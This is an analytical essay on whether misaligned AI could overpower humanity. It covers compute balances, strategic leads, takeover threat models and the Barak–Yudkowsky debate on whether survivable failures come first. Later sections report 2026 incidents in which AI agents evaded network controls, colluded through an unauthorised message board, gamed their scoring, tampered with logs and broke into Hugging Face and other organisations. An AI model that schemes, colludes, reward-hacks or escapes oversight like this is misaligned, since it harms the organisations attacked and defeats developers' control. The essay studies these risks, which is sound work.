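The example also shows that a big enough lead would be decisive, so the dispute is about how big the lead must be. Other countries have contained North Korea without disarming it, and a misaligned AI could likewise be too dangerous to remove while falling far short of ruling the world. An AI might be harder to contain than North Korea, since it could copy itself onto rented servers and might not care about survival as North Korea's leaders do.

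### How much compute works for defence

Barak simplifies the problem by measuring intelligence in units of compute. Some goes to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to neutral commercial work. He thinks order holds today because societies spend more on defence and policing than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI makes both sides more effective, so he expects order to hold as long as defenders have more AI compute than attackers.

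Suppose attackers have 2 percent of the world's compute, defenders have 20 percent and businesses have the other 78 percent. The defenders stay ahead unless a unit of compute is more than ten times as effective in attack as in defence. If businesses could switch all their compute to defence in an emergency, it would have to be more than 49 times as effective.

Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but argues that this advantage has a limit and that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one terror attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. This is true of bombs and guns but less true of a contagious disease, which spreads without further effort from the attacker.

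Barak's argument depends most on the assumption that aligned systems predominate. If the models doing the commercial work were misaligned and sided with the attackers, the attackers would have 80 percent of the compute and the defenders 20 percent. He wants developers to always spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of compute on safety research, monitoring and countermeasures. That would help keep the models aligned but can't guarantee it.

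### Whether a better strategist would win

Barak also doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds attackers back. He thinks Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 might never have happened if the attackers had foreseen the results, which mostly didn't serve their aims. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that judged its chances better would make fewer hopeless attempts and might wait until it was likely to succeed.

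Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because chance and other people's decisions matter more the further ahead one plans. Similarly, elaborate weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage fades at longer range. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests, in which future heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

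They therefore think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have strong AI for short-term work such as engineering and programming. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the AI-run company would have a large advantage.

Chess is a counterexample that their own essay mentions. For years, teams of a person and a program beat programs playing alone. According to the essay, there appear to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would contribute nothing. Politics is far less predictable than chess, so people may stay useful there much longer, but this isn't guaranteed.

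Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. It dates from the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but the same technique later produced the reasoning models. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much in manipulating people, arguing that it doesn't help much in talking a child out of a toy. But in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted adults' opinions more than champion debaters did.

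One of the essay's readers objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that people can't match. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking, research and production, and a system much better than its opponents at all three could succeed even with an ordinary plan.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough to dominate everyone else a "decisive strategic advantage." Someone with that advantage might still not dominate, because they might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

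Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that continuous progress doesn't prevent such a lead. He supposed that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one project would still gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo's evidence was military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. That guess is generous, because a Germany stranded in 1910 would soon have run out of imported materials that nobody yet produced. But if a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years would be enough if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo considered leads of that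 length fairly common in technology. He also thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later retracted part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote "My original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if its field produces 100 ideas a year. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

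He compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents research that everyone can read, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

A reader then asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, the overall speed matters less than the share of progress that one project makes in secret. Suppose dominance takes a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old pace. A company that makes 30 percent of all progress, hides it, and uses everything its rivals publish would have that lead once the world had made 100 years' worth of progress. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, that would take 1 to 10 years, or 3 to 30 years for a company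 with a 10 percent share. Both estimates assume nobody steals or rediscovers the hidden ideas.

This is close to Kokotajlo's revised view, in which a company with 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to overpower everyone else. Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, without having to fight it. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company.

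Governments might sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival pulls ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect this response. The saboteurs wouldn't need equally good AI, only a way to damage the project and enough warning to use it. An AI that had secretly spread across many rented servers would be a much harder target than a known data centre.

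### Numbers in place of genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, even without superior intelligence. He supposes that they merely match people at remote work and, for whatever reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky assumes a training run of 10^30 FLOP for a system that needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computing power used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The system's owner could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it. Karnofsky compares them to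 a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

A similar calculation for models like today's gives a much smaller number. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens. Generating one token takes about 2N, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training budget therefore pays for

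6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, could generate 45 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it. An AI worker producing 10 tokens a second without stopping would generate about 315 million a year, so that compute is enough for about 140,000 worker-years. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 workers at once. That is about as many workers as a few very large companies employ, and far fewer than the number of humans.

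Karnofsky's figure is about 2,000 times higher because he assumes an enormous training run. At 10 tokens a second, that run corresponds to about 33 quadrillion tokens of training text. Epoch AI's data on released models gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training Grok 4, and Karnofsky assumes 2,000 times that.

The estimate for today's models could be too high, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, and a reasoning model may use thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance. It could also be too low, because reinforcement learning makes the training budget larger and a big company owns many more chips than it uses for any one training run. Better algorithms for running models would also raise the estimate.

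Model size cancels out of the formula, so a larger model's training compute is enough to run more copies of it only if its developer also trains it on more text. On fixed hardware, fewer copies of a model can run if it has more active parameters, which are those used to compute each token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. A model with ten times as many active parameters needs ten times as much compute per token, so the hardware that runs one copy of it can run ten copies of the smaller model.

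Whether ten copies of a smaller model outperform one copy of a larger model can depend on the length of the task. Suppose the smaller model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the larger one 99.5 percent, failures are independent, and somebody can recognise a successful attempt. On a 100-step task, the larger model succeeds 61 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of the ten smaller-model copies succeeds is 99 percent. On a 1,000-step task, those chances fall to 0.7 percent for the larger model and 0.04 percent for the ten copies.

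Having more models therefore helps most with short jobs that are easy to check. Much routine defence work is like this, including looking for flaws in code and watching networks for intruders. A Hex player with ten times its opponent's training compute wins 91 percent of games, but because having more models helps, that figure overstates the danger from a model that has to face ten older ones at once.

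But the two sides are unlikely to start with equal hardware. An AI that escaped onto a few rented servers would have a tiny share of the world's best chips, while one that gained control of its developer's data centres from within could start with a large share. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AI workers because it is profitable, so the companies themselves would build up most of such a force.

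Keeping the number of AIs low also carries a risk, which Karnofsky describes using the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world had plenty of computing power and few AIs using it, a single AI that escaped could rent servers and copy itself with little competition.

### How close the rivals are

The leading models are very close in capability. Using Epoch AI's figures, The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, four models released between February and April were within 1.6 points of one another: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark.

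The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by a few months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 index points, in the first months of 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a gap of three months and 7 points. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate a similar gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind in December.

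The gap in AI capabilities is wider between countries than between companies. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

The gap seems somewhat wider in cybersecurity than on the general index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

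AISI warned that this narrowing might not last, because open models had not yet matched the large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the index. The Decoder describes another test, in which the British and American institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models in offensive work.

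If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a lag of t months corresponds to a lead in effective compute of

g^(t/12).

The table uses the estimated growth of 15 to 30 times a year.

| Comparison | Lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 2.0 to 2.4 times |
| Open models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 2.5 to 3.1 times |
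| Open models in cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 2.5 to 7.3 times |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 4.9 to 7.3 times |
| Chinese models, largest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 14 months | 24 to 53 times |

A four-month lag is less than half of a tenfold step in effective compute. By Jones's rule of thumb for Hex, the leader would win 71 to 76 percent of games, a clear advantage but far from domination. The 8-point gap suggests a larger lead of four to six times the effective compute, if a tenfold step is worth 10 to 13 points.

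These lags could mean something different once AI speeds up research. Suppose algorithms begin to improve ten times as fast as now. If every company speeds up at the same moment, the leader keeps its advantage of about 2.5 to 3 times in effective compute, and the four-month lag shrinks to three or four weeks. But if each rival speeds up only when its own AI reaches the necessary level, four months after the leader's, the leader by then has about 70 to 670 times the rival's effective compute. These are Kokotajlo's two cases, the common wind and the cars that each accelerate on their own. Which one applies depends on whether rivals get the leader's new methods and best models.

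Not everyone who can download a strong model can run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single chip scores 23 points below. A hospital or a small utility might therefore have to defend itself with a much weaker model than the best open one.

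### Unreleased models and restricted access

All these lags compare released models, but a takeover could begin with a model that its developer is using only internally. METR's report on Anthropic showed that a company can have several models stronger than the one it sells. If a developer kept its best model to itself for six months, and open models were four months behind released ones, it would be ten months ahead of anyone who relied on open models. That lead corresponds to about 10 to 17 times the effective compute. Other companies may have unreleased models too, so the gap between the leading companies could be much smaller.

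Secrecy may also slow rivals down. Developers can partly catch up by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, but they can't do this with a model that its owner never releases.

A developer may restrict access to protect the public. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period when defenders with the best closed systems can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to download. An open release can't be undone, and users can remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

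The window helps only if the people who maintain important systems have access to the model and act in time. A head start of four to seven months is very short compared with how long some systems have taken to replace insecure technology. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that a file is genuine, in 1996, and practical attacks followed in 2004. Barak notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

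In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or limit advanced AI to a privileged few, because they concentrate power. He accepts some restrictions for safety, but the difficulty is that his own argument relies on many parties having comparable systems. Restricting a model to trusted defenders can strengthen them against criminals while leaving everyone weaker relative to the developer, or to the model itself if it is misaligned.

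### If attack is cheaper than defence

A slightly stronger defender may still lose if attacking takes much less work than defending. An attacker can choose the weakest of a thousand networks, while defenders have to protect them all. Running an attack is also getting cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money bought about 45 times as many attempts. Defenders can use the cheaper model too, but they still have to install the fixes.

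Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak rejects it because he expects aligned superintelligent systems to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. He cites the Covid pandemic as proof that governments can act quickly and impose harsh measures. But governments took those measures after the virus had begun to spread, and the measures didn't stop it.

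Computer security may offer defenders a more lasting advantage. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people write far more software whose security they can prove mathematically. If the proof covers the right properties, even a more intelligent attacker won't find the flaws it rules out and would have to go around the software, for example by bribing an employee or finding an older machine. No comparable proof exists for the human immune system, so AI might favour defenders in computer security but attackers in biology.

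### When the rivals fail together

A balance of power also requires the rival systems to stay on the human side. Karnofsky argues that it gives no protection if AI systems share a goal that conflicts with human goals and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo compares this to a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect and form a new coalition.

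Misaligned systems from different companies wouldn't necessarily cooperate, because their goals could conflict with one another as well as with human goals, and one system might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it. But the companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may share flaws. Suppose five systems each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If those chances are independent, all five are misaligned in one case in 100,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all misaligned, this happens in at least one case in 20.

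A new model would face many older systems almost as capable as itself only if somebody were still running them. Customers tend to move to a better model soon after its release, and developers shut down old ones to free up chips. Within a few months, much of the hardware that could have run independent defenders might be running copies of the new model. Those copies would be more likely to act together than different models would, because they have the same parameters and so would tend to pursue the same goals in similar situations.

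## Whether smaller failures would come before a catastrophe

If nearly equal AI systems could all turn on people together, safety depends on finding their flaws while people can still survive a failure. Barak expects many such chances. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would still face a later attempt that they couldn't test in advance. Barak and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2025, and the following summer AI agents broke into several real organisations, providing some events to compare with the arguments.

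### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but those methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky used the phrase "first critical try" earlier, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He also wrote there that he wasn't claiming the problem would be impossible for human science to solve given a century.

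The book's online supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. If you tested a colleague by making him the mock dictator of a town, the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

In the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bobs. They would start as interns and go on to manage teams, and one might eventually be mayor of a real town. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while doing everything else imperfectly.

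He describes a sequence of models, each more capable than the last. If models tend to pursue hidden aims, he expects people to observe it well before superintelligence. He finds it implausible that one of these models would care only about taking over, identify with its successors, and wait for a much later model to act. Developers would use what they learned from earlier problems to deal with the next one, rather than having to go straight from stopping a chatbot from giving out drug recipes to stopping a takeover. If things were going badly, the harm would grow roughly exponentially, as capabilities do, and everyone would see it.

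Yudkowsky replied that even if the move between the two periods is continuous, people still have to generalise from the first, when they can observe their failures and learn from them, to the second, when a failure kills them. Another reader remarked that Barak seemed to accept this and to be arguing that people would be able to do it. That is a fair account of the dispute, and it leaves open how much people can learn about the first model able to overpower humanity from the last one whose failures they can survive.

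Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that developers can't learn enough from earlier AIs, though he insists he never said they can learn nothing. He compares the problem to the loss of NASA's Mars Observer. NASA had experience from earlier missions, understood the physics well and tested the probe carefully for years. It lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe, and that conditions will change far more for AI than they did for the probe.

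His other space example is about losing the ability to make corrections. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could never send another. Developers now correct AI models by retraining them, and they would likewise lose the ability to correct a model that could resist retraining.

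These cases show that careful people can fail at something they can try only once, but they don't show how often that happens. Barak complains that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed and leaves out the ones that worked. Yudkowsky also uses the French defences of 1940, which Germany went around, leaving France no second attempt. One of his readers pointed out that the German attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. So having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that practice will be a poor guide.

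Surviving the first critical attempt wouldn't end the danger either, because every later, stronger model would be another critical attempt. If each carried an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving fifty of them would be 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent. Barak's position therefore depends on his hope that each generation will be better aligned than the last, since staying as safe as today's models wouldn't be enough.

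### Systems that wait

The strongest objection in the thread almost certainly comes from Greenblatt, since Barak's reply addresses its author as Ryan and the author mentions a recent post of his own that fits Greenblatt's *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers*. A schemer is an AI that hides its aims from its overseers until it would benefit from acting on them. The objection describes a scenario in which schemers above some capability level X can reliably avoid detection and are willing to help one another, but AI systems together become able to take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, though their methods would have to keep working up to Y.

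Schemers just below X would be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them. If a new training method made the signs of scheming disappear, nobody could tell whether it had removed the hidden aims or taught the model to hide them better. The schemers that researchers catch might also differ in important ways from those they miss.

The distance between X and Y determines how long the false reassurance would last. If they were two tenfold increases in effective compute apart, developers would see clean results for about 16 to 20 months at the present pace, or for two months if AI research sped up to one tenfold increase a month. A longer gap would give researchers more time to invent better ways of detecting schemers, but people would also grow more confident that the models were safe.

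If AI systems instead become strong enough to threaten a takeover before they can hide reliably, then Barak is right and botched attempts will come first. He expects this because hiding is hard. Suppose copies of a misaligned model carry out a billion tasks a year and give themselves away once in a million tasks, or a thousand times a year. To have an even chance of never giving themselves away in a year, they would have to do so less than once in 1.4 billion tasks.

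But a slip helps only if somebody recognises it among the ordinary errors. A model might also have little to hide. One reader suggested that it could conclude in one short thought that it can't win yet, and decide not to think about the subject again. It would then be helpful without pretending, so overseers could watch it for years without finding a lie.

Greenblatt calls his scenario relatively pessimistic and thinks people will probably be able to study scheming in advance. He worries more that they will be in a hurry, that they will have few distinct models to study because capable ones are expensive to train, and that companies may react badly to clear evidence of risk. He suggests, as one remedy, training schemers that don't share goals, since these should be more willing to take risks or accept deals. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but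 he still expects to learn from current models, even if he learns that the problem gets worse with scale.

Another reader of Barak's review gave an example of how smooth progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. In it, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it puts the chance at 23 percent. It looks harmless for 22 days and attacks on day 23. A cautious company might fool the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then attack on day 18, with an 18 percent chance of success, and if it failed, the company could study what happened. But if the AI was waiting for 99 percent, the same trick would provoke an attack with a 94 percent chance of success.

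Barak objected that there would be many copies and many companies, so some attempts would come to light early. This is plausible if AI systems differ in patience, though copies of one model might all wait for the same moment. Early attempts are dangerous in themselves, too. Suppose five systems attack in turn, when their chances of success are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If nobody improved any defences in between, people would survive the first two attacks with a probability of 72 percent and all five with a probability of

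0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A series of growing failures is useful only to people who act on the first ones.

### Which failures leave another chance

How much warning to expect also depends on what kind of takeover is possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity:

- One AI agent could do it without help from any other.
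- Several agents could do it by coordinating.
- Many agents could do it without coordinating, if they all grabbed power within a short period.
- Many agents could do it without coordinating, even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

He thinks people should try to prevent the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single agent. Coordination between agents is harder to rule out, because the obvious way to restrain a very capable agent is to use other capable agents, which might be able to take over together. People could delay this by relying partly on tools that aren't agents, or by denying agents the private channels they would need to plan together.

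The time between uncoordinated failures matters most. If a second agent escapes its developer's control six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they probably won't have if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith notes that failures could also cluster without prior agreement. A war might give many agents an opportunity at once, or other agents might join in after seeing one agent's attempt.

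Barak describes separate failures, each a little worse than the last. This pattern best fits a slow, uncoordinated catastrophe and least fits one caused by a single highly capable agent, because that agent would have the most to gain from waiting.

Carlsmith also separates two claims that people often conflate. One is that humanity must get the first critical attempt right, which is true of any disaster that must not happen even once. The other is that people can't learn enough from safer situations beforehand. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith leaves open whether such practice is possible with AI. He considers it a particularly important reason for doubt that AIs might actively work against attempts to study their motives.

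Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, are much more confident in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that there is a long range between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the same range, and people to notice problems and correct them along the way, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without anyone finding a general solution to alignment.

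The Microsoft example is weaker than it looks because Microsoft is made up of people, most of whom would refuse to help it attack the public. A company staffed by copies of one misaligned model wouldn't have employees who refuse. Carlsmith raises the broader question of how much our comfort with powerful groups of people depends on their motives and how much on other things.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. Under that theory, an AI that behaves badly is showing its alien motives, and one that behaves well may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office. The complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that an AI would conceal its motives perfectly. It has less force against Greenblatt, who says that schemers below level X should be detectable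 and that researchers should look for them.

Barak asked in the thread what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One reader wanted to see models fail almost no safety tests that were within their abilities, or humans fully understand the smallest GPT-2 model, but admitted that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view. Someone else asked Barak for the mildest event he would expect to lead to a pause in development. Less than a year later, two leading companies paused some of their work.

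### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

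Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had found within four hours a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs in the process.

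On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Also in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot.

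### Failures came early and grew

None of these systems was close to being able to overpower humanity, so failures did come well before any catastrophe, as Barak predicted. The failures have also grown more serious. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet for regularly cheating on coding tasks. In 2026, hundreds of agents cheated together and broke into another company while doing so. Barnett and colleagues had listed this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did it.

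Kokotajlo had expected less warning. He agreed with Barak in 2025 that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for any AI to scheme against its developer, seize its data centre or win over its leaders, and then get caught, before another succeeded. The July agents did much less than that, but they acted against their developer's controls on its own network and other people caught them. That is closer to the kind of warning Kokotajlo thought would be missing than his forecast would suggest.

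The July incident should also surprise Barak, who had been reassured by the lack of collusion among current models. The agents did collude, though only to get a better score. Most of them were copies of a single model, so the incident is not evidence that models from rival companies would cooperate. It does count against relying too much on isolation, one of Carlsmith's suggestions for preventing coordination, because the agents were in separate environments and still found a way to communicate.

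Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has reported a plan to gain lasting power.

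The incident is therefore good evidence about reward hacking but poor evidence about scheming. One of Yudkowsky's readers thinks the whole dispute depends on whether failed alignment produces reward hacking or scheming. A scheming model that can win gets only one mistake by its opponent to exploit, but one is enough. A model that cheats for a score can do great damage, but it has no particular reason to wait until it can win.

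How agents behave when they can't take over can't show what they would do if they could. Yudkowsky compares relying on such evidence to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The record also includes only detected failures. If those failures are all clumsy, either every misaligned system was clumsy or the careful ones went unnoticed. More incidents of this kind would add to what we know about clumsy systems but wouldn't show whether careful ones exist.

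In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. By Greenblatt's reasoning, it would be the last if the next generation passed level X. The agents in this attack left 70,000 messages for investigators to read, but more skilled and cautious agents might not leave such a record.

### Developers noticed late

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour that led to the break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions in the following weeks when models exploited security flaws or left their test environments, and says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them.

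The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

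OpenAI's technical report also says that the safeguards around its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but those safeguards weren't in place for this internal test. The most serious failure here came from a model that the public couldn't use, whereas Barak expects problems that laboratories overlook to show up once people use the models in the real world. He has warned elsewhere that it is risky for a company to use its AI only internally and without competition, and the incident supports that warning better than it supports his general optimism about deployment.

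Anthropic's delay may have been longer. Its earliest breach dated from April, and the company disclosed it at the end of July.

At the present pace, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes about eight months, so a developer who discovers in July what its models began doing in May is still studying fairly current systems. If AI research sped up so that each tenfold increase took one month, then after the same two-month delay the developer's newest models could have a hundred times the effective compute of those in which the behaviour began.

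The outside investigation was too narrow to explain where the behaviour came from. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but the web version of their report gives a period starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out.

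The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months. METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them the behaviour. The answers matter more to the dispute than the number of agents involved, because they would show whether the lessons from one model are likely to hold for the next.

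### What the developers changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In its technical report, it promises tighter network controls, regular security tests, closer monitoring, changes to training and a central team for handling incidents. OpenAI is therefore treating the break-in as a failure of alignment as well as security. Some of the monitoring relies on reading the models' written reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra can often work without writing its reasoning down.

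OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after that training run resumed. The incident of 20 September came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, so the new controls either had not reached that training run or had not worked there. OpenAI responded more quickly and broadly this time. It stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India links this pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to the probing of government websites.

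Three days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the strongest example in support of Barak's view, because a company held back a valuable product over a problem it had found before release. A year earlier, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that any company would do so.

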